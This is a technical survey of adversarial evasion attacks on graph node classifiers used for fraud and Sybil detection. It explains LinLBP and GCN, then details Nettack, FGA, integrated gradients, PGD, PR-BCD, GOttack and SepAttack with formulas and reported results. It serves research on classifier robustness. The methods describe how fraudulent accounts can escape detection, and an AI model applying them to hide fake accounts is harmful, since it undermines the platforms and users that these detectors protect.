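# Evasion attacks on graph neural network node classifiers, compared with attacks on collective classification

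## Two ways to classify nodes, and what it means to evade them

Node classification labels every node of a graph when only a few nodes start with labels. Its most familiar use in security is finding fraudulent accounts on a social network. Each node is an account, each edge joins two friends, and the operator has a short list of accounts that staff have already checked, some fraudulent and some normal. The classifier uses that list and the pattern of friendships to label the remaining accounts. Malware analysts face the same problem with files and the computers where they are found, and review sites face it with reviewers, reviews and products.

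*Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (Wang and Gong, 2019) divides node classification methods into two families. Collective classification spreads scores along the edges from the labelled accounts to all the others. A graph neural network (GNN) computes a list of numbers for each account by repeatedly combining the numbers of its neighbours, and it learns from the labelled accounts how to combine them. Collective classification has long been used in practice. *Graph-based Security and Privacy Analytics via Collective Classification* (Wang, Jia and Gong, 2018) notes that Symantec used it to detect malware and that Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain, used it to find fake accounts.

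People who run fraudulent accounts want to defeat both kinds of classifier, and they control part of the input. In an evasion attack, they befriend normal users, unfriend one another, rewrite profiles or register new accounts until the classifier labels a fraudulent account as normal. Researchers have designed most of these attacks for just one kind of classifier. Nettack, for instance, targets a GNN, while Wang and Gong's LinLBP attack targets collective classification. How well an attack works against the other kind depends a good deal on how each classifier turns edges into labels.

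The real graphs are large, and few of their nodes are labelled. The Twitter graph in Wang and Gong's experiments has about 21 million accounts and 265 million edges, each joining two accounts that follow each other. The 145,183 accounts that Twitter had suspended are labelled fraudulent, about 2.6 million active accounts are labelled normal, and the rest are unlabelled. The classifier receives the labels of 3,000 fraudulent and 3,000 normal accounts.

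### Collective classification

Collective classification relies on homophily, the tendency of linked accounts to share a label. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Structure-based Sybil Detection in Social Networks via Local Rule-based Propagation*, give the usual reason to expect homophily among fake accounts, or "Sybils". A fraudster can freely link his own accounts to one another, but a link to a normal user needs that user's cooperation. The assumption held on Tuenti but not on the Chinese network RenRen, where methods that rely on it did poorly. In the Twitter graph, 18 million of the 265 million edges, or about 7%, already join a fraudulent account to a normal one before anyone computes an attack.

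Wang and Gong built their attack on a collective classifier called linearized loopy belief propagation (LinLBP), which has just two parameters, θ and w. Every account u starts with a prior score q_u. The score is +θ if the account is on the list as fraudulent, −θ if it is on the list as normal, and 0 if it has no label, where θ lies between 0 and 1. Every edge has the same weight w. The posterior scores p, on which the final labels depend, are the solution of

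p = q + (A ⊙ W)p

A is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 for every pair of friends and a 0 elsewhere. W is a matrix with w in every entry, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, so A ⊙ W equals wA. Each account's score therefore equals its prior plus w times the sum of its friends' scores. The operator starts from p = q and recomputes the right-hand side until the scores converge, then classifies accounts with positive scores as fraudulent and those with negative scores as normal.

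Suppose an unlabelled account has three friends, two labelled fraudulent and one labelled normal. With the values from Wang and Gong's experiments, θ = 0.5 and w = 0.01, the first round gives the account a score of 0.01 × (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5) = 0.005. The score is positive, so the account is classified as fraudulent. If its owner befriends two more accounts labelled normal, the score becomes −0.005 and the account is classified as normal. Cutting the two edges to the fraudulent friends instead would give the same score. If the friends have no other edges, further rounds change these scores by less than 0.1%.

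In a larger graph the influence travels further. When the iteration converges, its solution can be written as a sum:

p = q + wAq + w²A²q + w³A³q + …

A labelled account therefore contributes ±θw^k for every walk of k steps between it and the account being classified. Each long walk contributes little, but there may be very many walks to a distant label. Doubling θ doubles every score and changes no sign, so an attacker does not need to know θ to predict the labels. The weight w does matter, because it determines how much distant accounts count relative to near ones.

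Whether LinLBP converges also depends on w. Wang, Jia and colleagues apply the standard result that an iteration of this form converges from every starting point if and only if the spectral radius of its matrix, ρ, is below 1. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of the matrix's eigenvalues. For LinLBP, this means wρ(A) < 1, or w < 1/ρ(A). Computing ρ(A) on a huge graph takes a lot of computation, but it is enough for w to be smaller than one over the largest number of friends any account has. A few accounts with very many friends can make that bound tiny. Wang and colleagues report that the average number of friends can replace the largest in practice. This can only hold for weights somewhat below one over the average, because ρ(A) is never smaller than the average number of friends.

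That last fact limits w. Wang and Gong allow any w up to 0.5, but their Facebook graph has an average degree of 44, so the condition fails there for every w above 1/44, or about 0.023. Their setting of 0.01 is below this limit, which is necessary for convergence but not sufficient. When the condition fails, the scores grow from round to round. In a connected graph, a single pattern in which all accounts' scores have the same sign tends to dominate, and the labels then depend on when the operator stops.

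The linear rule approximates an older method, loopy belief propagation (LBP), in which each account sends its neighbours messages about their probable labels and multiplies the messages it receives. LBP must store a message for each direction of every edge, and it may never converge on graphs with cycles. Wang, Jia and colleagues first simplify the message. If v is fraudulent with probability p_v, and two friends share a label with probability h, then the probability that its friend u is fraudulent, judging from v alone, is hp_v + (1 − h)(1 − p_v). With p_v = 0.9 and h = 0.6, this is 0.58. The influence of v on u is the deviation from the neutral value of 0.5, here 0.08, which is twice the product of the deviations of p_v and h from 0.5 (0.4 and 0.1). They then add the influences instead of multiplying them, using the approximation ln(1 + x) ≈ x for small x.

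The result is their detector SybilSCAR, whose constant-weight version is LinLBP with a factor of 2 in front of the weight. (Their convergence threshold is therefore 1/2 instead of the 1 given by the equation above.) The approximation is good when the evidence is weak. Gatterbauer (2015), in *The Linearization of Belief Propagation on Pairwise Markov Random Fields*, proved for a more general linearization that its labels match those of converged belief propagation in the limit of nearly uniform priors and edge strengths. The labels can differ when the priors and edge strengths are strong. The simplification was still attractive because it was fast and accurate on fraud data. In Wang, Jia and colleagues' own test on Twitter, 95.8% of the 10,000 accounts that SybilSCAR ranked most suspicious were real Sybils, against 77.5% for an LBP method and 0.33% for a random walk method.

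Random walk methods are the other large group of collective classifiers. Unlike LinLBP, their common form divides an account's score among its friends, so an account with a thousand friends passes a thousandth of its score to each.

Joint weight learning and propagation (JWP), the method of Wang, Jia and Gong, drops the constant weight instead. After each round, it adjusts the edge weights to move the labelled accounts' next scores towards their labels and to reduce the weight, possibly below zero, of edges between accounts whose current scores have opposite signs. On their Twitter data, the chance that a randomly chosen fraudulent account ranked above a randomly chosen normal one rose from 0.64 with constant weights to 0.73 with JWP. The effect of a new edge is harder for an attacker to predict under JWP because it depends on a weight that the method has not yet learned.

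### The graph convolutional network

The GNN against which researchers first built most attacks is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Its input has a second part besides the graph, a matrix X with one row of features per node. For an account the row might hold its age, its posting rate and the words in its profile. The usual version has two layers:

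Z = softmax(Â ReLU(Â X W⁽⁰⁾) W⁽¹⁾)

The matrix Â comes from the adjacency matrix in two steps. First, every account becomes a neighbour of itself, so that its own features count. Second, the network scales each entry by the degrees of both ends: the entry for friends u and v is 1/√((d_u + 1)(d_v + 1)), where d_u and d_v are their numbers of friends. Multiplying X by Â gives each account a weighted sum of its own features and its friends'. The matrix W⁽⁰⁾ turns the sum into a smaller set of new features, and the function ReLU replaces negative values by zero. The second layer repeats the combination with W⁽¹⁾ and yields one number per class, which softmax converts into probabilities. (W⁽⁰⁾ and W⁽¹⁾ have nothing to do with the constant matrix W in LinLBP.)

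Training starts these two weight matrices at random values and adjusts them by gradient descent to raise the probability, in Z, of the correct class for each labelled node. The labelled set can be small. Kipf and Welling used 20 labelled papers for each of seven subjects in Cora, a graph of 2,708 scientific papers. Every training step still uses the entire graph and the features of all nodes, labelled or not.

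GCN and LinLBP thus use the same edge differently. In LinLBP, a new friend adds w times its score to an account's score, however many friends either account has. In GCN, the friend's features have a weight of 1/4 if both accounts have three friends, but only 0.05 if one has three and the other has 99. Adding an edge in GCN also lowers the weight of every existing edge at either end. A two-layer GCN reaches only two steps, so features further away have no direct effect on an account's label, whereas LinLBP sums over walks of every length. LinLBP also takes labels as part of its input q when it makes a prediction, while in GCN they affect predictions only through the weights learned in training.

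An edge also means different things in the two methods. LinLBP with a positive w always treats an edge as evidence that two nodes share a label. Kipf and Welling wanted to avoid building that assumption into GCN's training objective because, they argued, edges "need not necessarily encode node similarity" and may carry other information. How far GCN departs from homophily in a given graph then depends on the node features and the trained weights.

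### Node embedding methods

DeepWalk, LINE and node2vec, which are sometimes counted as GNNs, work in separate stages. They first learn a vector for each node from the graph alone, without labels. DeepWalk, for example, takes many short random walks through the graph and treats them as sentences whose words are nodes, so accounts with similar surroundings get similar vectors. An ordinary classifier such as logistic regression then learns from the labelled accounts which vectors belong to fraudsters. As Kipf and Welling point out, each stage must be optimised separately, whereas GCN uses the labels to learn the node features and the final classifier together.

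This distinction matters when reading results on "graph neural networks". Wang and Gong test four methods under that name, but three of them, DeepWalk, LINE and node2vec, are embedding methods. Only the fourth, GCN, learns its features and its classifier jointly. A later paper by Wang, Jia and Gong (2020), *Semi-Supervised Node Classification on Graphs*, lists embedding methods separately from graph neural networks and compares both groups with a collective classifier that learns how strongly each pair of labels goes together across an edge.

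That paper also bears on whether collective classification is still worth attacking now that GNNs exist. It acknowledges that collective methods with constant edge strengths are often less accurate than GNNs, but reports that its own version, which learns the edge strengths, is both more accurate and faster. The paper is evaluating its own method, so the claim deserves some caution. Still, there is no good reason to treat collective classifiers as just a precursor to GNNs.

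### Four choices that define an attack

Two attacks are comparable only if they assume attackers with similar aims and powers. A threat model describes these aims and powers, and for node classifiers it consists of four choices.

The attacker usually wants to change the labels of particular accounts, the target nodes, and may sacrifice some of his other fraudulent accounts to support them. An untargeted attack is instead meant to lower the classifier's accuracy across the graph. Wang and Gong mention that an attacker could also try to get so many normal users flagged that the operator abandons the system.

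An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows the classifier and its parameters, the labelled accounts and the graph. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the classifier and can at most submit inputs and observe the labels or scores it returns. A grey-box attacker is in between, typically with access to the graph and some labels but not the trained weights. Such an attacker can train a substitute classifier, called a surrogate model, and compute the attack on that. Papers define these terms differently, so readers need to check what each paper assumes the attacker knows.

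Wang and Gong consider separately whether the attacker knows LinLBP's parameters, the training labels and the complete graph. An insider might know all three. An outsider would have to guess the parameter w, use their own accounts as examples of fraud and a sample of other accounts as examples of normal users, and collect part of the friendship graph with a web crawler.

An attacker's capability is what the attacker can alter. This may include adding or deleting edges, changing node features, or adding new nodes with their own edges (node injection). On a social network, these correspond to sending friend requests, editing a profile and opening new accounts. LinLBP in the form above has no feature matrix, so editing a profile can affect it only if the operator uses profile data to set the priors. In a GCN, the same edit directly changes the input feature matrix X.

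The budget limits how many changes the attacker may make. Often it is a maximum number of changed edges, which treats all edges as equally easy to change. This is convenient but unrealistic, since a fraudster can connect two of his own accounts at will but must deceive, bribe or hack someone to form a friendship with a normal user. Wang and Gong therefore also simulate a graded cost. Changing an edge between two fraudulent accounts costs 1, an edge to a normal account the attacker has already compromised costs 10, and an edge to any other normal account costs 100. They stress that only the order of these figures is meaningful. They also limit the number of edges the attack may change at any one node to K, because social networks often cap the number of friends.

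### Two measures of success

For fraud detection, the natural measure of evasion is the false negative rate (FNR), the share of malicious target nodes that the classifier labels benign. If the classifier labels 90 of an attacker's 100 target accounts benign, the FNR is 0.90. Measuring the attack's effect also requires the FNR without the attack, because the classifier may miss some fraudulent accounts anyway.

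Much of the work on GNNs uses citation graphs, where the classes are research subjects and none of them is malicious. The usual measure there is the misclassification rate, the share of tested nodes that receive any wrong label. This rate can differ sharply from the FNR. Suppose an operator tests 1,000 accounts, of which 50 are fraudulent, and the classifier labels every one correctly before the attack. An attack that makes 45 of the fraudulent accounts look normal produces an FNR of 0.90 but a misclassification rate of only 4.5%. An attack that gets 200 normal users flagged as fraudulent leaves the FNR at zero but raises the misclassification rate to 20%. Some authors compute the misclassification rate over the target nodes alone, which brings it closer to the FNR.

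### Evasion and poisoning

Researchers in machine-learning security usually distinguish two kinds of attack by when they happen. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input after training so that the fixed classifier makes a mistake. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the data that the operator then uses to train the classifier. The distinction is clear enough for a spam filter, where rewording a message is evasion and adding mislabelled messages to the training set is poisoning.

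The distinction between evasion and poisoning is less clear on graphs, because the nodes to be classified and the labelled nodes belong to the same graph. LinLBP has no training stage in the ordinary sense. The operator sets θ and w, and the method uses the labelled accounts and all the edges each time it makes a prediction. A fake friendship changes the input to that prediction, but it also changes the paths through which the training labels affect it. Wang and Gong call their edge changes evasion and reserve "poisoning" for tampering with the labels, for example by reporting normal users as fraudsters on a site that builds its training list from user reports. This convention is reasonable for a classifier with fixed parameters. It fits JWP less well, because JWP learns new edge weights from the graph the attacker has altered.

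Whether an attack on a GCN counts as evasion depends on what the operator does after the graph is altered. If the operator keeps the weights W⁽⁰⁾ and W⁽¹⁾ from the clean graph and only recomputes Â, the attack is evasion in the strict sense. If the operator retrains on the altered graph, the fake edges are part of every training step and the attack is poisoning, even though the attacker did nothing different. Nightly retraining therefore turns an evasion attack into a poisoning attack within a day. The same edges may also do more or less damage after retraining, because the weights have changed.

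Embedding methods such as DeepWalk and LINE leave even less room for pure evasion. They learn their vectors from a particular graph, so a new friendship does not change a stored vector until the operator learns the embedding again.

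## Attacks that change edges or features using a model of the classifier

An attacker who wants a GCN to mislabel one node has too many possible sets of edge changes to try them all, even on a small graph. In Cora-ML, a citation graph of 2,810 papers, each paper has 2,809 possible edges, so there are about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ ways to pick five of them to add or delete. Nettack and its successors avoid this search by using a model of the classifier to work out how much each change would help. The model is either the operator's own trained GCN or a surrogate that the attacker trains.

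### Nettack's surrogate and its margin

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, designed Nettack to change the label of a single target node. The attacker controls a set of attacker nodes and can change their features, and can add or delete any edge with at least one end in that set. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node. In an influencer attack, the target is not an attacker node, so the attacker works through other nodes, such as the hijacked accounts of the target's friends. The budget Δ limits the total number of edges and features changed.

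The attacker wants the GCN to assign the target a class c other than its current class, c_old. Zügner and colleagues measure progress by the log-probability of the most probable other class minus the log-probability of c_old. For a fraud detector with two classes, this is the log-probability of "normal" minus that of "fraudulent", and the label flips when the difference becomes positive. They assume the operator retrains the GCN after the attack, so solving the problem exactly would require a new training run for every set of changes considered.

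Nettack replaces the GCN with a simpler surrogate to make the problem manageable. The attacker removes the ReLU function between the two layers, so that the two weight matrices merge into one matrix W:

Z′ = softmax(Â²XW)

He trains W once, on the clean graph. Softmax subtracts the same amount from the log-probability of every class at a given node, so it has no effect on the difference between two classes. The quantity to maximise for a target v₀ is therefore

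L = max over c ≠ c_old of [Â²XW]_{v₀,c} − [Â²XW]_{v₀,c_old}

L, which Zügner and colleagues call the surrogate loss, is the margin by which the surrogate scores the wrong class above the correct one. Each row of XW gives the class scores computed from one node's own features, and row v₀ of Â² gives each node's weight in the target's class scores. Only nodes within two steps of the target have a weight above zero.

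Suppose a fraudulent account, the target, has two fraudulent friends who have no other friends. For each of the three accounts, the score for "normal" in XW minus the score for "fraudulent" is −1. The target's margin is a weighted sum of these differences, with a weight of 0.44 for the target and 0.34 for each friend, so it is −1.12. The target then befriends a normal account with a difference of +3 and no other friends. The new friend gets a weight of 0.27, each old friend's weight falls to 0.27, and the margin rises to −0.17. A second friend of this kind raises the margin to +0.45, and the surrogate labels the target normal.

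The new edges therefore help by bringing in favourable features and diluting the unfavourable ones. A normal account with 99 other friends would contribute much less by itself, because its features would have a weight of only 0.013. However, its friends' features would also reach the target.

### How Nettack chooses its changes

Nettack makes one change at a time. At each step it calculates the value of L that each allowed edge or feature change would produce, and makes the change with the highest value. It then repeats the calculation on the altered graph until it has used up the budget. This greedy search is fast, but it can miss the best combination, because the best pair of changes may not include the best single change.

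The method is practical only if each score is cheap to compute. Recalculating Â² for every candidate edge would be slow, but a single edge affects few of its terms. For two different nodes u and v,

[Â²]_{uv} = (a_uv/d_u + a_uv/d_v + Σ_k a_uk a_kv/d_k) / √(d_u d_v)

Here a_uv is 1 if u and v are friends and 0 otherwise, d_u is the number of u's friends plus one, and the sum runs over the other nodes k, though only common friends of u and v contribute to it. Adding or deleting the edge between m and n changes only d_m, d_n and the terms that contain m or n. Nettack subtracts the old terms and adds the new ones, which takes constant time per entry. It needs only the target's row, and most entries in that row are zero.

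Features are easier still. If c remains the strongest other class, L is linear in X, and changing feature i of node u from 0 to 1 changes L by exactly

[Â²]_{v₀,u} (W_{i,c} − W_{i,c_old})

Changing it from 1 to 0 has the opposite effect. The total running time grows in proportion to Δ × |𝒜| × (N × t + D), where |𝒜| is the number of attacker nodes, N the number of nodes, t the size of the target's two-step neighbourhood and D the number of features.

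### Keeping the changes plausible

A budget alone does not prevent changes that look odd. Nettack therefore rejects any change that fails one of two tests.

One test concerns the number of edges per node. In many real networks these degrees roughly follow a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree x is proportional to x^−α. Nettack estimates α for the original graph, for the altered graph and for both lists of degrees combined. It then uses a likelihood ratio to compare two hypotheses: that one power law produced both lists, or that each list has its own. The test statistic is

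Λ = 2 × (log-likelihood with separate α's − log-likelihood with one shared α)

Nettack allows a change only if Λ stays below 0.004. This threshold is less strict than it sounds. Two independent samples from the same power law would exceed it about 95% of the time, but the two degree lists come from nearly the same graph and are not independent. Λ starts at zero and increases as the changes add up, so the threshold in effect limits how far the whole degree distribution may drift. Λ is a poor measure of whether an individual account looks suspicious, since a fraudster who suddenly befriends ten strangers hardly affects the degree distribution of a large network.

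The other test always allows removing a feature, but allows adding one only if it fits the features the node already has. Nettack builds a graph in which two features are neighbours if they occur together at some node. It then computes the probability of reaching the new feature by starting at one of the node's existing features, chosen at random, and moving to a random neighbour. The new feature passes if this probability is more than half the highest probability any feature could have.

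For example, suppose a node has two features, with 4 and 10 neighbours in this graph. The highest possible probability is ½ × (1/4 + 1/10) = 0.175, so the threshold is 0.0875. A new feature that has occurred only with the first has a probability of 0.125 and passes, while one that has occurred only with the second has 0.05 and fails. Having occurred with very common features, such as words found in almost every abstract, therefore adds little to a new feature's probability.

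The feature test affected which words Nettack changed on Cora-ML, where the features are words in paper abstracts. Without the tests, one of the words it changed most often in papers on neural networks was "david", which no abstract in that class contained. With them, its usual choices included "probabilistic" and "bayesian", which already occurred 25 and 28 times in that class.

### What Nettack achieved and what it assumes

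When Nettack could alter both edges and features, about three changes on average were enough to make the surrogate misclassify a node. Edge changes had more effect than feature changes.

The changes face a harder test when the operator retrains a real GCN on the altered graph. The experiments in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* used 40 targets in each of five random splits of the data. All were nodes that the surrogate had classified correctly: ten with the highest margins, ten with the lowest and twenty chosen at random. The budget depended on the target's degree. The table gives the share of targets that the retrained GCN still classified correctly.

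| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| FGSM, direct | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Random edges to other classes | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack, influencer | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

Zügner and colleagues adapted the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack from image recognition, to graphs. It came close to Nettack on the two citation graphs but did worse than adding random edges on Polblogs, a graph of political blogs. The influencer attack, which used five random neighbours of the target as attacker nodes, was much weaker than the direct attack on every graph. Someone who controls the account they want to hide is therefore much more likely to succeed than someone who controls only accounts connected to it.

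After direct attacks, the classifier misclassified nearly every target, whether or not it was retrained. Targets with many edges were only slightly harder to attack. Among those with more than 100 edges, the share classified correctly still fell from 1.0 to 0.05.

Nettack does not need the operator's trained weights, but by default it assumes that the attacker knows the whole graph, all the features and the training labels. Most authors call this a grey-box attack. Direct attacks were still effective when the attacker saw only the 10% of Cora-ML nearest to the target, though they needed more changes. Influencer attacks required knowledge of about 75% of the graph.

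Giving all changes the same cost is harder to justify for social networks. Under Wang and Gong's graded costs, ten new friendships with uncompromised normal users have 100 times the cost of ten edges among the fraudster's own accounts, but Nettack counts ten changes in both cases. In the small example above, both useful edges led to normal accounts and so had the higher cost. Nettack's search would not favor a slightly weaker edge with a much lower cost.

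Nettack also handles one target at a time. A fraudster with 100 accounts to hide has to run it 100 times, and the edges he adds for one account alter the neighbourhoods of others. The objective measures an edge's effect only on the current target, so it doesn't favour edges that help several targets. This limitation and the equal costs matter little on a citation graph, but they do matter in Wang and Gong's comparison of Nettack with an attack designed for LinLBP.

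### Scoring changes by their gradients

Nettack computes the exact effect of a change on a simplified model, while the fast gradient attack (FGA) keeps the ReLU function and estimates the effect. In *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) train an ordinary two-layer GCN on the original graph and define a loss that increases as the probability of the target's true class falls. They then treat each entry of the adjacency matrix as continuous and compute the derivative of the loss with respect to it.

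A positive derivative suggests adding the edge, and a negative one suggests deleting it. Since friendships are mutual, FGA averages the derivatives for (i, j) and (j, i). It discards impossible changes, such as adding an edge that already exists, and makes the remaining change with the largest derivative in absolute value. It recomputes the derivatives on the altered graph after each change and stops after K changes. The attacker may limit changes to edges at the target, limit them to edges elsewhere, or allow any pair of nodes. FGA changes only edges and has no counterpart to Nettack's plausibility tests.

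Chen and colleagues, who invented FGA, reported from their own tests that it had higher success rates than Nettack and changed fewer edges, both on GCN and on embedding methods such as DeepWalk and LINE. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026), which compares the attacks under a common protocol, reports better results for Nettack than for FGA in at least one group of results.

FGA's score can mislead because it is a derivative, which describes the effect of a very small change, while an edge can only be absent or present. Suppose that raising an edge's entry from 0 to a changes the loss by 2a − 3a². At a = 0 the derivative is +2, so the edge looks useful to the attacker. But adding the whole edge (a = 1) changes the loss by −1, which makes the attack worse. Zügner and colleagues found the same problem in practice when they plotted gradients against the actual change in loss.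 The gradients were often poor approximations, and some had the wrong sign.

Integrated gradients are meant to correct this. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019) takes the technique from image recognition, where it measures how much each part of an image contributes to a prediction. For a missing edge, the attacker computes the derivative at several points as the entry rises from 0 to 1 and averages the results. For an existing edge, the attacker does the same as the entry falls from 1 to 0. In the example, the derivatives at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 are +1, −1 and −3, and their average is −1, the true effect of the edge.

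If only one entry varies, the integral of the derivative over the interval equals the actual change in loss. With enough points, the method therefore estimates the change in loss that the attacker would find by changing the entry and running the network again. The method also works for features, and it keeps the ReLU function that Nettack removes.

The drawback is the amount of computation. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) points out that the attacker has to go through the whole adjacency matrix and compute several gradients for each edge. FGA gets all its scores from one gradient calculation per step.

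### Treating edges as continuous during the search

Projected gradient descent (PGD) adjusts all possible edge changes together, whereas FGA, Nettack and integrated gradients make one whole change at a time. PGD gives each possible change a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means no change and 1 means adding or deleting the edge. The attacker moves all these numbers a small step in the direction that increases the attack loss. If the new numbers exceed the budget or fall outside the range from 0 to 1, the attacker projects them, which means moving them to the nearest point that satisfies both limits.

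For instance, if the budget is two edges and three changes have values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the projection subtracts about 0.13 from each to bring the total down from 2.4 to 2. Further steps may raise one value and lower another, so the attacker can abandon a change that looked good at first, which greedy search rarely does. At the end, the attacker has to convert the values into actual edge changes. One way is to treat each value as a probability, draw several random sets of changes, and keep the most damaging set that fits the budget.

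PGD can also attack many nodes at once, because its loss can be a sum over them. But the attacker needs gradients from the classifier or a close substitute, and converting the result to whole edges can lose much of what the search gained, since a solution with many half-edges may have no good equivalent. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* adds that PGD uses only the gradient at the current state of the graph and ignores how the gradient varies as an edge's value moves between 0 and 1. PGD therefore shares some of FGA's problem.

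Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *EvA* that moving from discrete edges to continuous values leads to solutions far from the best ones and rules out any objective without a gradient. They instead use an evolutionary algorithm that searches directly over whole edge changes. If they are right, experiments with PGD and similar attacks make classifiers look safer than they are.

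### Reducing the number of candidates

These attacks become difficult on a large graph. Wang and Gong's Twitter graph has about 2.2 × 10¹⁴ pairs of accounts that an attacker could connect or disconnect, which is too many to store even one number per pair.

SGA works on a small subgraph around the target. Alom, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *GOttack*, describe it as a gradient-based attack on this smaller graph. A two-layer GCN uses information only from nodes within two steps of the target, so deleting an edge in a remote part of the graph doesn't affect the target's prediction. But the most useful edge to add often connects the target to a distant node, so the attacker also needs some candidates from outside the target's current neighbourhood.

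PR-BCD (projected randomized block coordinate descent) is closer to PGD, but it assigns continuous values to a random block of possible edge changes instead of to every pair of nodes. After some gradient steps, it keeps the changes that look promising and replaces the others with new random ones. Its memory use therefore depends on the block size, not on the square of the number of nodes. However, some useful edges may never enter a block. On a graph with 10¹⁴ pairs, a block of ten million covers only one pair in ten million at a time.

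Alom and colleagues noticed that gradient-based attacks often connected their targets to nodes in similar positions in the graph, so they built GOttack, which considers only nodes in those positions.

GOttack describes a node's position using graphlets, small connected patterns of up to five nodes. In a chain of five nodes, the two end nodes are interchangeable, the two next to them are interchangeable, and the middle one has a position of its own. Each group of interchangeable positions is called an orbit. GOttack counts how often each node occupies each of the 73 orbits. Orbit 15 is the end of a five-node chain. Orbit 18 is an end position in a branched pattern, three edges from another endpoint. GOttack selects as candidates the nodes that occupy these two orbits more often than any other orbit.

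The attack then works much like Nettack. For each candidate node u, it calculates how adding or deleting the edge between u and the target would change the margin of the linearized GCN, and it makes the best change. The attacker needs the whole graph and the training labels but not the target model. Counting the orbits takes time, but it is done once per graph rather than once per target.

Alom and colleagues explain the choice of nodes by homophily. Nodes far apart tend to have different labels, and nodes in orbits 15 and 18 lie at the edge of the graph. They also give a theorem showing that random walks take longer to reach such nodes, but this greater distance implies different labels only if homophily holds. They report that the pattern is weaker on graphs where neighbours often have different labels.

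Part of the effect may also come from the way GCN scales edges. Peripheral nodes tend to have few edges, and GCN gives more weight to a new neighbor with few edges. If this matters more than distance, GOttack should be less effective on classifiers without that scaling.

In the paper that introduced it, GOttack had the highest average misclassification rate over 155 tasks and took about 55% as long as the fastest competing attack.

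### SepAttack: choosing features by formula

Nettack can change features, but the later methods described so far, except integrated gradients, concentrate on edges. SepAttack, introduced in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026), changes only features. It computes the best change directly from a formula instead of searching for it.

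They use the same simplification as Nettack and remove ReLU from a GCN with L layers. If ΔX is the change to the feature matrix and W the product of the weight matrices, the class scores change by Â^L ΔX W. The attacker wants to make this change as large as possible:

maximise ‖Â^L ΔX W‖₂² subject to ‖ΔX‖_F² ≤ γ

The norm in the objective is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The budget γ is the sum of the squared entries of ΔX. When features are binary, each flip adds 1 to this sum, so γ is the number of flips. However, the formula below allows fractional changes, which binary features do not.

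The solution follows from considering the two outer matrices separately. In a connected graph, the largest eigenvalue of Â is 1, and no other eigenvalue is as large in absolute value. Multiplying by Â^L therefore never lengthens a vector. It preserves the full length of just one pattern across the nodes, in which the entry for node u is proportional to √(d_u + 1), with d_u the number of u's friends. The matrix W, in turn, stretches one direction in feature space more than any other. Mafi and colleagues call this direction w₁ and the square of its stretch factor λ₁. No perturbation within the budget can make the objective larger than γλ₁, and this one reaches it:

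ΔX* = √γ v₁ w₁ᵀ

Here v₁ is the degree pattern, scaled to length 1. The result has rank one, so every node's features change in the same direction and only the amount differs. An account with 99 friends receives a change five times as large as one with three friends, because √100 is five times √4. The degree factor v₁ depends only on the graph and the weight factor w₁ only on the trained network, which is the "separation" in the paper's title. If the attacker controls only some of the nodes, the paper suggests keeping the same proportions on those nodes and setting the rest to zero, but it does not claim that this is optimal.

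Mafi and colleagues tested the two factors by replacing each with a random vector. With a total change of length 10 spread over all nodes, the full attack reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 82.6% to 65.4%. Accuracy did not change with a random weight factor, and fell only to 81.1% with a random degree factor. On Cora-ML, where the features are continuous, the full attack reduced accuracy from 85.5% to 28.1%, while the attack with a random degree factor reduced it only to 74.3%.

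Both factors clearly matter, but the formula is optimal only for the linearized model. Against the real GCN, a version of PGD that changes features in 40 gradient steps did more damage than SepAttack on all four citation graphs. It lowered accuracy by 23.0 points on Cora, compared with 17.2 for SepAttack, and by 76.2 points on Cora-ML, compared with 57.4. SepAttack had the highest average misclassification rate, by 6.5 to 11.9 points, on three small graphs of university web pages where linked pages usually have different labels. Mafi and colleagues connect this to a largest eigenvalue of about 2.2 to 2.3 for those graphs. That is hard to reconcile with their proof that the value is exactly 1 for every connected undirected graph, so the explanation needs checking even if the measurements are sound.

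In attacks on single targets, SepAttack had a higher reported success rate than Nettack and integrated gradients when all three could change only features. This held in all 20 combinations of two datasets (Cora and CiteSeer), two modes (changing the target's own features or those of its neighbours) and five budgets (one to five features). The direct attacks with one and five changes compare as follows.

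| Direct attack | Cora, 1 change | Cora, 5 changes | CiteSeer, 1 change | CiteSeer, 5 changes | Time per target (Cora / CiteSeer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SepAttack | 13.0% | 23.0% | 8.5% | 19.5% | 5 ms / 12 ms |
| Nettack, features only | 8.0% | 19.5% | 5.5% | 10.5% | 352 ms / 417 ms |
| Integrated gradients | 3.5% | 13.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 154 s / 524 s |

The attack is about 70 times faster than Nettack on Cora but only about 35 times faster on CiteSeer. Some of the differences in success rate are also small. Each rate covers 200 attempts (40 targets in each of five runs), so 23.0% against 19.5% is 46 successes against 39. The difference in success rate on CiteSeer is more convincing.

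The degree factor plays no part in these 20 results. To attack one target t, Mafi and colleagues derive a different version of the formula. The graph factor becomes each node's influence on the target, [Â^L]_{u,t}, and the weight factor becomes the difference between the weights for the new class and the old one. For a two-layer GCN, the score for changing feature i of node u is then proportional to

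[Â²]_{u,t} (W_{i,c} − W_{i,c_old})

This has the same form as Nettack's feature score. With the same weights, the same pair of classes and no further restrictions, both methods would choose the same features.

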